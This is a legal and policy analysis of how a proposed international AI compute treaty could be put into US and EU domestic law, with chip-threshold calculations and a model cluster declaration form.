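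A declaration requirement attached to a license, contract or benefit covers only companies that apply for one. The United States has no general federal license for operating a data center, and owners of existing clusters may need nothing further from the government. China could reach more companies through licensing because those that sell data-center services there need a telecommunications license, though a company that runs servers for its own use may not. In the United States, section 102 of the CWC Implementation Act also bars officials from making anyone waive constitutional rights connected with the convention as a condition of a government contract or benefit. Without such a clause in a compute statute, an agency might try to use contracts to obtain consent to searches that the Constitution allows a company to refuse.

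### Bills in Congress

If neither the survey power nor licensing is enough, Congress would have to legislate. The main AI bill of 2026 is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), the 269-page draft includes reporting duties and mandatory outside audits for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. A duty on developers would not by itself cover a landlord or cloud provider that trains no models, so a treaty would need a separate duty based on hardware.

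ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expect the GAAIA draft to fail in committee or on the House floor. Industry, civil society and labor groups have all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. St. George's *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026) reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

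Two narrower bills deal with data center buildings. Under a bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, any AI data center larger than 50 megawatts would have to file a yearly report on its environmental effects with the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). These reports would identify large sites but would not cover their chips. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. A halt to construction would not produce an inventory of existing clusters.

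The U.S. Congress has considered something closer to a cluster register. In the previous Congress, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Several of the sponsors had published a framework in April 2024 proposing that companies selling or renting out large amounts of AI hardware report big acquisitions to an oversight body. The bill died when that Congress ended.

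### Acting without Congress

*Medellín v. Texas* would make it hard for a president to bypass Congress and impose the duty by executive order, relying on the treaty itself. President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to comply with an international court's judgment on foreign prisoners, and the Supreme Court held that he could not turn a treaty obligation into binding domestic law on his own. Urgency would not necessarily give a president the power either. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it.

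Congress and the president could save time by handling the agreement and its domestic law together. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but Congress can also approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law with a majority in each house. It did this in 1972 for the first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic missiles. The law approving a compute agreement could also contain the duty to declare, which would avoid a gap like the one that opened in 1997.

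But Congress could not safely leave later changes to the treaty body. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions made by members of the Montreal Protocol after the United States joined were international commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. It reached this conclusion partly because a different reading would raise doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. In the United States, an agency would therefore probably have to adopt each new cluster threshold, though the statute could require Commerce to do so within days.

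### Federalism

Opponents could argue that a small cluster in a university basement is a local matter beyond Congress's power. The traditional reply is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which Missouri challenged a federal law protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain. The Supreme Court held that Congress may pass laws necessary and proper for carrying out a valid treaty, even where it might otherwise have lacked the power.

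A prosecution under the CWC Implementation Act later tested this principle. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for Bond without overruling *Missouri v. Holland*. It held that Congress had not clearly indicated that the act should cover such a local crime. Three justices would have found the act unconstitutional in her case.

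A compute statute should be safer because chips move through international supply chains and cloud providers sell access to them across state lines. Congress could therefore rely on its power over interstate and foreign commerce without needing the treaty. After *Bond*, the drafters should still state explicitly that the law covers small clusters and clusters used only locally. They should also give the work to federal staff, because *Printz v. United States* (1997) bars Congress from ordering state officials to run a federal program. Congress could not, for example, make state utility regulators collect the declarations.

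### Reports and inspections

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, but a duty to file reports raises little difficulty under it. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order for company reports and said that such demands are valid if the agency has authority to make them, they are not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. A demand for the number, type and location of a company's AI chips would easily pass this test.

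Entering a data hall is different from requiring a declaration because the government would probably need a warrant if the operator refused. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor refused to let a workplace safety inspector in, and the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant. The government could get one by showing that it had chosen the site under a neutral inspection plan, without showing that the company had probably broken the law. The government can inspect some closely regulated industries without a warrant, but it would probably lose if it tried to treat AI clusters as one of them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries in its case law (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards) and refused to add hotels. It also held that hotels must have a chance to seek independent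 review before being punished for refusing to hand over guest records, which could matter for cloud providers' customer lists.

The chemical rules offer a workable compromise. The Bureau of Export Administration proposed that Commerce obtain an administrative warrant if an owner does not consent to a routine inspection. The Senate insisted on more protection for owners in challenge inspections, which another state can request at any site it suspects. If the owner refuses one of these, officials must obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. For an undeclared cluster, the evidence for that warrant might come from foreign intelligence that a government is reluctant to show even to a judge.

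### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a company could argue that a compulsory declaration is forced speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. The court objected that the requirement made companies give opinions on a controversial subject.

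Counting chips involves no such opinion. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings confidentially to the financial regulator, noting that only the regulator would see the report. A cluster declaration resembles that report. The 2024 rule was more open to legal challenge because it also asked developers about the dangers of their models and what they had done about them. Congress could protect the hardware register by putting those questions in a separate section of the statute, so that a court could strike them down without affecting the rest.

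### Taking property

A declaration leaves the chips where they are, but the MIRI draft might also require owners of small clusters to move their chips to larger sites. That could count as a taking that requires compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the compensation rule to movable goods when it held that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it. An owner told to deliver servers to a government facility would have a similar claim.

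The government would answer that the owner still had title to the chips and could use them remotely, so the law only regulated where they could operate. Courts judge such regulations more leniently under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing the owner's financial loss, its reasonable expectations as an investor and the character of the government's action. This defense would be stronger if owners could choose among several private sites and weaker if the government chose the site and controlled access. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so buying out a thousand clusters of that size would cost about $500 million, which may be cheaper than years of litigation.

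The information in a declaration can also be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets that a company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Congress anticipated such claims in the CWC Implementation Act, which allows owners to sue the United States if the actions of OPCW staff amount to a taking of their property. A compute statute would need the same provision, since an American company probably could not sue the treaty body itself.

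## Dividing the task between the European Union and its member states

The 27 member states of the European Union (EU) have given part of their law-making power to common institutions. The European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, adopt them. A member state that joined a compute treaty might therefore need an EU law to meet some of its obligations under the treaty.

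Lawyers call the power to act in a given field a competence, and the EU's founding treaties recognize three main kinds:

- **Exclusive competence.** Only the Union may legislate, as with customs duties and trade policy.
- **Shared competence.** Both levels may legislate, but member states only where the Union has not. The internal market and energy fall here.
- **Member-state competence.** Whatever the treaties do not give to the Union stays with the states. The treaties name national security expressly.

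When an international agreement covers matters from more than one group, the Union and its member states usually both join, which makes it a mixed agreement. The Paris Agreement on climate change is one. Mixed agreements are slow because each member state has to ratify them under its own constitution. The EU and Canada signed a mixed trade agreement in October 2016, and eight years later several national parliaments still had not approved it.

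### Finding a legal basis

Every EU law needs a legal basis, an article that gives the Union power to adopt it. When several articles could apply, the EU's Court of Justice normally chooses based on the measure's main purpose, and it accepts two articles only if the law has two inseparable aims, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), on an AI convention discussed below.

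Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the most promising basis for a cluster register. It lets the Union harmonize national laws to improve the internal market, and it is the main basis of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because the Union has no general power to regulate the market. A law based on Article 114 must remove real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, or prevent likely ones. A compute treaty would make such obstacles likely, since each of the 27 member states would otherwise set its own forms and deadlines for companies that work across borders.

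Opponents would say that a register's true purpose is security. Ireland made a similar argument against a 2006 directive that required telephone and internet companies to store traffic data for criminal investigations, and it lost in 2009. The Court found that diverging national rules had imposed costs on companies, and that the directive regulated what companies stored and left the rules on police access to national law. It struck the directive down in 2014 for violating privacy. The 2009 reasoning would give an EU law a good chance of surviving if it only required operators to file declarations, but not if it also set rules for how intelligence services use the filings.

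Article 207, on trade, gives the Union exclusive competence but covers less of the subject. It could support reports on AI chips that enter or leave the EU, but not declarations of clusters already installed there, because operating a cluster is not external trade. The Union already uses the article to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the Court held in 1995 that such controls remain part of trade policy even when their motive is security.

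Article 194, on energy, covers efficiency and security of supply, and is the legal basis for the EU's database of data-center energy use. The article would justify asking operators for a site's power draw, but hardly for the number and model of its chips.

The Union can also gain exclusive power over treaties on a subject by adopting internal legislation on it. In the ERTA case (1971), member states were negotiating an agreement on the working hours of truck crews when the European Community, the EU's predecessor, already had a regulation on the subject. The Court held that once common rules exist, member states may not accept obligations toward other countries that affect those rules. (The European Commission lost the case anyway, because the talks had begun before the regulation.) Article 3(2) TFEU now contains this principle. The Commission applies it where EU law already covers the area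 of a treaty to a large extent.

A cluster register would probably fail that test today, because no EU law makes companies declare their AI chips. A treaty limit on training would change EU rules, so the Union would probably have exclusive competence over that part. The AI Act allows companies to sell models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations if they meet certain safety duties, while the MIRI draft would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup>. If the EU created its own compulsory register before the treaty, it would gain exclusive competence over much of the reporting too. Governments that want their own seat at the treaty body therefore have a reason to be wary of such a law.

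Ministers could instead treat the compute treaty as arms control and join it under the EU's common foreign and security policy. This would normally require unanimity. The EU's founding treaties also forbid legislation under that policy, so any duty on companies to declare clusters would still need Article 114 or national statutes.

### How far the security exceptions reach

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Under Article 346 TFEU, no state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and states may also protect those interests in the production of and trade in arms. A broad reading of these articles would let any government keep its clusters out of an EU register.

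The Court of Justice reads the security exceptions in EU law narrowly. Finland relied on the arms exception when it refused to pay customs duties on imported military equipment. The Court ruled in 2009 that a state must prove it needs the exception. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), several governments argued that EU law did not apply to rules requiring telecom companies to keep data for the intelligence services. The Court disagreed because the rules imposed duties on private companies.

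On that reasoning, EU law would cover a commercial operator's duty to declare, even if the state wanted the data for security reasons, but not a cluster that a defense ministry owns and runs. The difficult case is a commercial cluster whose operator rents some of the chips to the armed forces. The host state could reasonably withhold what those chips are doing, but it would have more trouble showing that it must also conceal a data center that a private company openly operates.

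### Three precedents

All 27 member states belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but the EU does not, because the convention is open only to states. Each member state reports separately to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. However, the EU's dual-use rules cover exports of many of the chemicals listed in the convention. If a compute treaty were open only to states, the EU could act through its members. The European Court of Justice accepted this arrangement in 1993 for a labor convention on chemicals at work that the Community could not join itself.

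Nuclear material is the main example of central reporting. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) dates from 1957 and has the same members as the EU but its own treaty. Its current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards*, which took effect on July 6, 2025, and replaced a regulation from 2005. Operators file electronically, directly with the Commission, which may pass the data to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

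| Filing | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Full description of a new installation | 200 days before nuclear material first arrives |
| Change to the purpose, type or layout | 20 days before work starts |
| Most other changes | 30 days after completion |
| Changes in the stock of nuclear material | Monthly, within 15 days of the month's end |

National governments keep a role. The 26 members without nuclear weapons are parties to the main IAEA agreement alongside the Community. Under a later protocol, each of these states names a representative for every nuclear site, who must send the Commission a general description of the site. The representative is responsible for filing on time, and the operator for the accuracy of the content. A state may also group small holders of nuclear material together and have a national office file for all of them. A compute law could do the same for universities and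 startups with a few dozen chips.

The European Commission exempts installations assigned to defense in France, the only member state with nuclear weapons. A French installation that handles both civil and defense material must still declare its technical characteristics, with exceptions for national security. This rule would be a sensible starting point for data centers that serve both companies and armies, though all 27 states might claim the exception under a compute treaty.

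Euratom inspectors work for the Commission. If an operator refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. The Commission can also put a company under outside administration for up to four months, as it did to a German fuel manufacturer in 1990. These powers come from the Euratom treaty, which does not cover computer chips. Every member state would have to ratify an amendment to extend the treaty to chips.

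Central reporting can also be slow to reform. The European Commission proposed the new safeguards rules in December 2023 (European Commission, 2025) and adopted them 17 months later. Operators do not have to use some of the new forms until October 2028.

The EU joined the Council of Europe's AI convention without its member states. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and its members include all EU countries and many of their neighbors. Its convention sets principles for protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies use AI. The EU signed it in September 2024 and ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Union joined alone because the convention coincides so closely with the AI Act that the Union has exclusive competence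 under Article 3(2).

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in mid-2026, and only the EU had ratified. Because the EU's members are not joining individually, those three ratifications must come from non-EU countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The EU also wants 27 votes in the convention's governing conference, and if it cannot get them, the Commission is to propose letting the member states join too. A compute treaty would need to specify how many ratifications and votes the EU counts for, and whether its members count separately.

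The AI convention has an important weakness as a precedent for a compute treaty. It excludes national security, whereas a compute treaty would be largely about security. In its decision on the convention, the Council of the EU tells the Commission not even to discuss national security activities at the conference. The Council also leaves the division of competence in any future AI agreement to be settled case by case. A compute treaty would most likely be a mixed agreement, because the EU has exclusive competence over trade, shared competence over the market and none over military clusters.

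### What the EU already collects

Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the condition for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of general-purpose models must also document the computing resources and time used for training, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. Companies that release their models as open source are exempt from some of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

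This information describes models, and nobody could build a register of clusters from it. Ten thousand H100s running at half their top speed would reach the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 23 days, and a thousand would reach it in about 230 days, so crossing it does not show how large a cluster is. The duty depends on offering the model in the EU, not on where the hardware is, so a developer may have rented the chips, used several sites or trained the model in Texas. A cluster in Finland might train models only for customers outside the EU, or only run finished models, and its owner would have nothing to notify.

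The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published in June, deals more directly with computing hardware. It aims to triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. Article 15 would require the Commission to monitor the computing capacity available in the Union, the demand for it and the gap between them. But the article would not require operators to file anything, so the Commission would have to rely on surveys, market research and data collected under other laws.

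The act is not yet law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on November 18. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that month on lawmakers' efforts to make Europe less dependent on foreign providers. Parliament and the Council could still amend Article 15 to require operators to report their chips, but they might hesitate to put a new burden on data centers in a law meant to attract them.

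### Brussels or the capitals

The best argument for EU-level reporting is that chips and computing jobs cross the Union's internal borders freely. A truck carrying servers from Germany to the Netherlands passes no customs post, so neither country gets a record of the shipment. If a company ran 12 H100s in Aachen and another 12 across the border in Heerlen on the same jobs, the MIRI draft would treat them as one covered cluster, because they work together and exceed 16 H100-equivalents. But if each country applied that threshold only to the chips on its own territory, the company would not have to declare either site. An EU regulation would solve this. It would also bind companies directly and take effect on the same day everywhere, whereas with national statutes the EU's figures would be incomplete until every parliament had legislated.

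Speed is a weaker argument for acting through the EU than it appears, because even an unusually fast regulation would miss the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline unless the EU adopted it before the treaty took effect. The AI Act took about three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its becoming law in mid-2024. Central filing would also put the location of nearly every commercial cluster in Europe in one database, which would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

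Supporters of national reporting can point out that governments have most of the means of enforcement. They run the police and the criminal courts, they know the sites, and they alone can account for military clusters. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that 27 national authorities can report separately to one treaty body. That record is less reassuring for compute, because a cluster, unlike a chemical plant, can be split between sites in different countries and linked by fiber-optic cable.

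National enforcement also depends on the host state's willingness to act against companies it wants to keep. The EU's data protection law leaves most cases against large technology companies to the country where they have their European headquarters. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over data transfers, but only after a board of the other national regulators had instructed it to impose a fine. Small host states such as Ireland and Luxembourg would face the same pressure to be lenient with companies that operate clusters.

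Neither level can do the whole job well. The EU is better placed to write the rules and compare the figures, and the member states to enter buildings and punish offenders.

### A workable division

The table below is a proposal based on these precedents. It assumes a mixed agreement and an EU regulation under Article 114.

| Task | Commercial clusters | Military and intelligence clusters |
|---|---|---|
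| Define the form and threshold | Commission, following the treaty | Each state, following the treaty |
| Receive filings | Host state's national authority, through a shared EU portal | A security-cleared national office |
| Inspect | National officials, joined by Commission staff in cross-border cases | National officials |
| Fine | Host state, with the Commission as a backstop | Each state, under its own service rules |
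| Report to the treaty body | Commission, with a separate total for each state | Each state |

The Commission would need a quick way to change the threshold. The AI Act already lets it amend the 10<sup>25</sup> figure through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Some EU laws add an urgency procedure, in which the rule applies at once and lapses if either institution objects. This procedure would suit the MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency changes.

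Filings should go to the state where the chips are, even if the company has its headquarters elsewhere. The European Commission chose the opposite rule for its cloud proposal, in which a provider applies to the authority where it is established and other states have 60 days to object. That rule works for assessing documents, but an inspector who has to count servers needs legal power in the state where the servers are.

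The regulation could give the host state a fixed period, perhaps six months, to fine the company, after which the Commission could impose the fine itself. The Commission can already fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Prison sentences would still be left to national law because the EU cannot create crimes that apply directly to individuals, though it can sometimes require member states to create them.

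Suppose a Danish company installs 2,000 H100s in northern Finland. It files one declaration through the portal, which goes to both the Finnish authority and the Commission. Finnish officials check the declaration and may visit the site. Before the company moves 500 of the chips to Sweden, it files the move, and the portal lowers the Finnish total and raises the Swedish one. If the Swedish authority cannot find the chips at the new address, the Commission asks both authorities to investigate. Finland can fine the company if the chips never left, and Sweden can fine it if they are at an undeclared Swedish site. If the Finnish army rents 200 of the chips still in Finland, the company still declares all 1,500 there, and Finland answers any questions from the treaty body about the army's use of its 200.

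## Turning the treaty's definition into a declaration form

A company must first be able to work out whether it has to file a declaration. The MIRI draft is detailed enough to test against real equipment, though its numbers are provisional. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version published alongside the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the numbers as best guesses, left in to make the text more concrete.

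### What counts as a covered cluster

Scher and colleagues define a covered cluster as one with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place or work on the same job, or if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.

The draft measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which American export controls on chips also use:

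TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because engineers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies, and including it puts fast, rough arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on one scale. An H100 can perform 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,184, and the definition covers any cluster above that figure.

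The number 15,824 is both the TPP of one H100 and the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations per second, because the bit length and the number of chips are both 16. A clerk could easily confuse the two measures and misstate a cluster's size by a factor of 16.

The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of sixteen H100s. Scher and colleagues included it to make it harder for developers to spread illicit training across many small sites. It also covers much slower hardware. The H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under American export controls, has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed. Fourteen H20s would be a covered cluster, although together they are about as fast as two H100s. The definition in the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies version of *Article II* has no memory limit and rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations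 per second instead of 989 trillion, so a statute would have to specify which text it implements.

The draft applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster". Read literally, "any set of AI chips" covers any 17 H100s in a country, even if they belong to 17 strangers in different cities, which makes the three conditions for counting chips together pointless. This is evidently not what was intended, since one of the draft's examples is three servers "residing in the same building". A statute should therefore drop the words "any set of AI chips or".

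### Testing the definition on real servers

Manufacturers usually sell H100s in servers of eight. Two such servers come to exactly 16 H100-equivalents, and the draft covers only clusters above 16, so a company could own both without filing. If it put a third in the same building, the total would be 24 H100-equivalents, with a TPP of 379,776, and it would have to declare all three. A threshold that exactly matches a common purchase is likely to cause problems. For example, if an official rated the H100 at 990 trillion operations but kept the limit of 253,184, two servers would exceed it.

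A single newer server can cross the threshold. NVIDIA lists its eight-chip B200 server at 36 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, but according to a footnote, that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The treaty formula excludes sparsity, so the correct figure is 18 quadrillion, and an owner who missed the footnote would declare twice that. The server's TPP is therefore 288,000, or 18.2 H100-equivalents, and its 1,400 gigabytes of memory also exceed the limit.

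The table adds figures for the newer Rubin chips, calculated from the June 2026 datasheet by NVIDIA, which describes its specifications as preliminary.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | Memory (GB) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 16 | 1,280 | No |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 24 | 24 | 1,920 | Yes |
| One eight-chip B200 server | 18.2 | 18.2 | 1,400 | Yes |
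| One two-chip Rubin board | 8.1 | 17.7 | 576 | Depends on bit length |
| One four-chip Rubin board | 16.2 | 35.4 | 1,100 | Yes |
| One eight-chip Rubin server | 32.4 | 70.8 | 2,300 | Yes |

The draft defines an H100-equivalent both by 16-bit speed and by TPP, but does not specify which bit length to use when the results differ. H100s and B200s work about twice as fast when the bit length halves, so their TPP stays about the same. A Rubin chip is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is more than twice as high at 8 bits. The owner of a single board with two Rubin chips could therefore conclude in good faith either that it must file or that it need not. American export controls use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. A treaty annex should do the same, because developers now train models at 8 bits.

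Tenants in a shared building can also form a covered cluster without knowing it. Suppose one company keeps two H100 servers in its cage, a locked enclosure inside a data hall, and an unrelated company keeps one in the next cage. No cable connects the two companies' servers, but the draft counts all three as one cluster of 24 H100-equivalents. If the law counted each owner separately, neither company would have to file, but a developer could then hide three servers by registering them to three shell companies.

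A workable rule would add up all the chips at one site that are owned or run by companies under common control. It would combine the chips of unrelated owners only if a fast link or a shared job connected them. This would spare the two companies in the example, but the state would fall short of the treaty's literal text. The national authority would still need a total for the building from someone who knows what all the cages contain.

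The law must also define a site, because *same place* could mean a room, a building or a campus with a dozen data halls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security features built into chips, lists the definition of a data center among the questions an international body would have to settle before requiring registration.

### Sixteen chips or a hundred thousand

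The American rule proposed in 2024 has a threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, equal to about 101,000 H100s at 989 trillion operations per second each. This is more than 6,000 times the MIRI threshold.

Even that comparison assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The text in the Federal Register excludes sparsity but does not specify a bit length. A company using Rubin chips in racks of 72 would have reached the threshold with 348 racks at 16 bits, or with 40 racks at 4 bits, a format the manufacturer also offers for training.

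The proposal also required links faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the executive order behind it (Mayer Brown, 2024). The MIRI draft's threshold is far lower, at 25 gigabits per second, and modern servers easily exceed it. A B200 server's network ports can carry about 6,400 gigabits per second. The American definition also included machines that were "transitively connected", which is worth borrowing. Under that rule, if server A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to one cluster even without a cable between A and C.

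The American threshold would have covered only the largest training sites. A company with 50,000 H100s could have reached 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in less than six hours without having to register. The MIRI threshold would cover far more owners. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the training limit, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. They also set a target date for registering each size.

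| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Critics of the MIRI threshold reasonably argue that 16 H100s is too low. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take 16 H100s about a thousand years. Such a run would still take 64 H100s about 250 years, and raising the threshold to 64 would spare many laboratories and small companies the paperwork.

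Scher and colleagues answer that they aim to enforce the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which 64 H100s could reach in six months. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for caution because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. Scher and colleagues expect any agreement to be one or two years away, by which time better algorithms will have made each operation more productive. They add that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and they think the threshold might have to fall to eight H100s.

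MIRI concedes that governments probably cannot monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably, but argues that a two-year training run would be longer than any before it and someone might notice. This is a fair argument for the 16-H100 threshold, but it doesn't justify expecting the register to be complete.

Much of this dispute is about the training limit. If negotiators set that limit at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and still wanted undeclared clusters to need two years to reach it, the declaration threshold could rise to 1,600 H100-equivalents. A legislature that finds a threshold of 16 unworkable would therefore have to reopen the training limit, which it could not do alone.

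### What the register contains and when it is due

Article V requires each state to list the location, type and quantity of the chips in its covered clusters, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the connections between them. Serial numbers are the most useful for exposing cheating, because officials can match them against sales records and can tell if an owner has shown inspectors the same chips at two sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identifier, digitally or physically during production, and requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer to a registry. "Where available" would then be unnecessary for new chips.

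The draft sets deadlines for states, and domestic law would have to set earlier ones for companies. The right-hand column is a suggestion.

| Filing | State to treaty body | Company to national authority |
|---|---|---|
| First register | Within 120 days of entry into force | Within 90 days |
| Update | At least every 90 days | Every 90 days, a month before the state's update |
| Planned transfer of chips | At least 14 days before, with approval required | At least 21 days before |
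| Emergency transfer | As soon as practicable | The same day |

The draft is inconsistent about the deadline for the first register. Article V gives states 120 days to locate and list every covered cluster, but the plan in its appendix allows two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. These deadlines are compatible if the 120-day register lists every cluster that owners have declared, and officials spend the rest of the two years looking for undeclared ones. The treaty would have to allow this explicitly, because otherwise a state that reported a forgotten university cluster in the second year would be admitting a breach.

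Transfers also need a more practical rule. Large operators constantly replace faulty chips, and under Article V each chip sent back to the manufacturer would need 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval. A standing approval for repairs, with serial numbers reported afterward, would keep clusters running while still allowing the chips to be tracked.

### A model form

No government has yet issued a form for this purpose. The proposed form below contains every item Article V requires and the details a national authority would need to check them. The example uses a fictional company with three B200 servers in a rented hall near Dublin.

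| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarant | Legal name, registration number, contact person | Example Compute Ltd, no. 000000, head of operations |
| 2. Reason for filing | First declaration, update, transfer or disposal | First declaration |
| 3. Location | Address, building, hall and cage | Unit 4, Hall B, cage 12 |
| 4. Other parties | Owner of the chips, operator and landlord, if different | Landlord: Example Halls Ltd |
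| 5. Chips | Model and quantity | B200, 24 |
| 6. Condition | Number running, switched off, in storage or broken | 23 running, 1 broken |
| 7. Identifiers | File of serial numbers | Attached, 24 entries |
| 8. Size | TPP, H100-equivalents and memory | 864,000; 54.6; 4,200 GB |
| 9. Connections | Type and speed of links between servers and to other sites | 400 gigabits per second between servers; none to other sites |
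| 10. Chips elsewhere | Other AI chips under common control, however few | 8 H100s in Cork |
| 11. Planned changes | Additions, moves or disposals in the next 90 days | 8 B200s to arrive in March |
| 12. Confirmation | Name and signature of a responsible officer | Signed by a director |

Companies should not have to calculate field 8 themselves. The national authority could publish a list of chip models with their TPP and memory, and the online form could do the calculation. That would prevent errors over sparsity and bit length. If the treaty body changed the threshold in an emergency, the authority could search its existing records for the clusters affected.

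Fields 5 to 9 describe equipment that an inspector can count or test. The form has no field for what the chips are computing. That may change daily, and the MIRI draft covers it separately, through reports on training runs and checks at each site.

### Where the drafting can fail

Legal thresholds for technology often use a measurable proxy for the real concern. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how such rules stop working because of careless drafting or unforeseen technical change. Chip speed is a proxy for the ability to train a dangerous model, and an owner who wanted to stay off the register could exploit it in several ways.

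The simplest way to avoid declaring a cluster is to split it. A company with 32 H100s could keep eight in each of four cities, connected by ordinary internet lines. None of the four sites would count unless the chips worked together on one job, and officials could not tell from outside whether they did. Article V forbids states to break up clusters or reassign chips to evade the rules, and it allows smaller groups to stay undeclared only if owners do not rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. A statute would have to turn this into a duty on owners. Because motive is difficult to prove, it would be better to require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in the country to list every site, however small. Field 10 collects this list from companies that already file, but the statute would have to extend the duty to companies that own only small groups.

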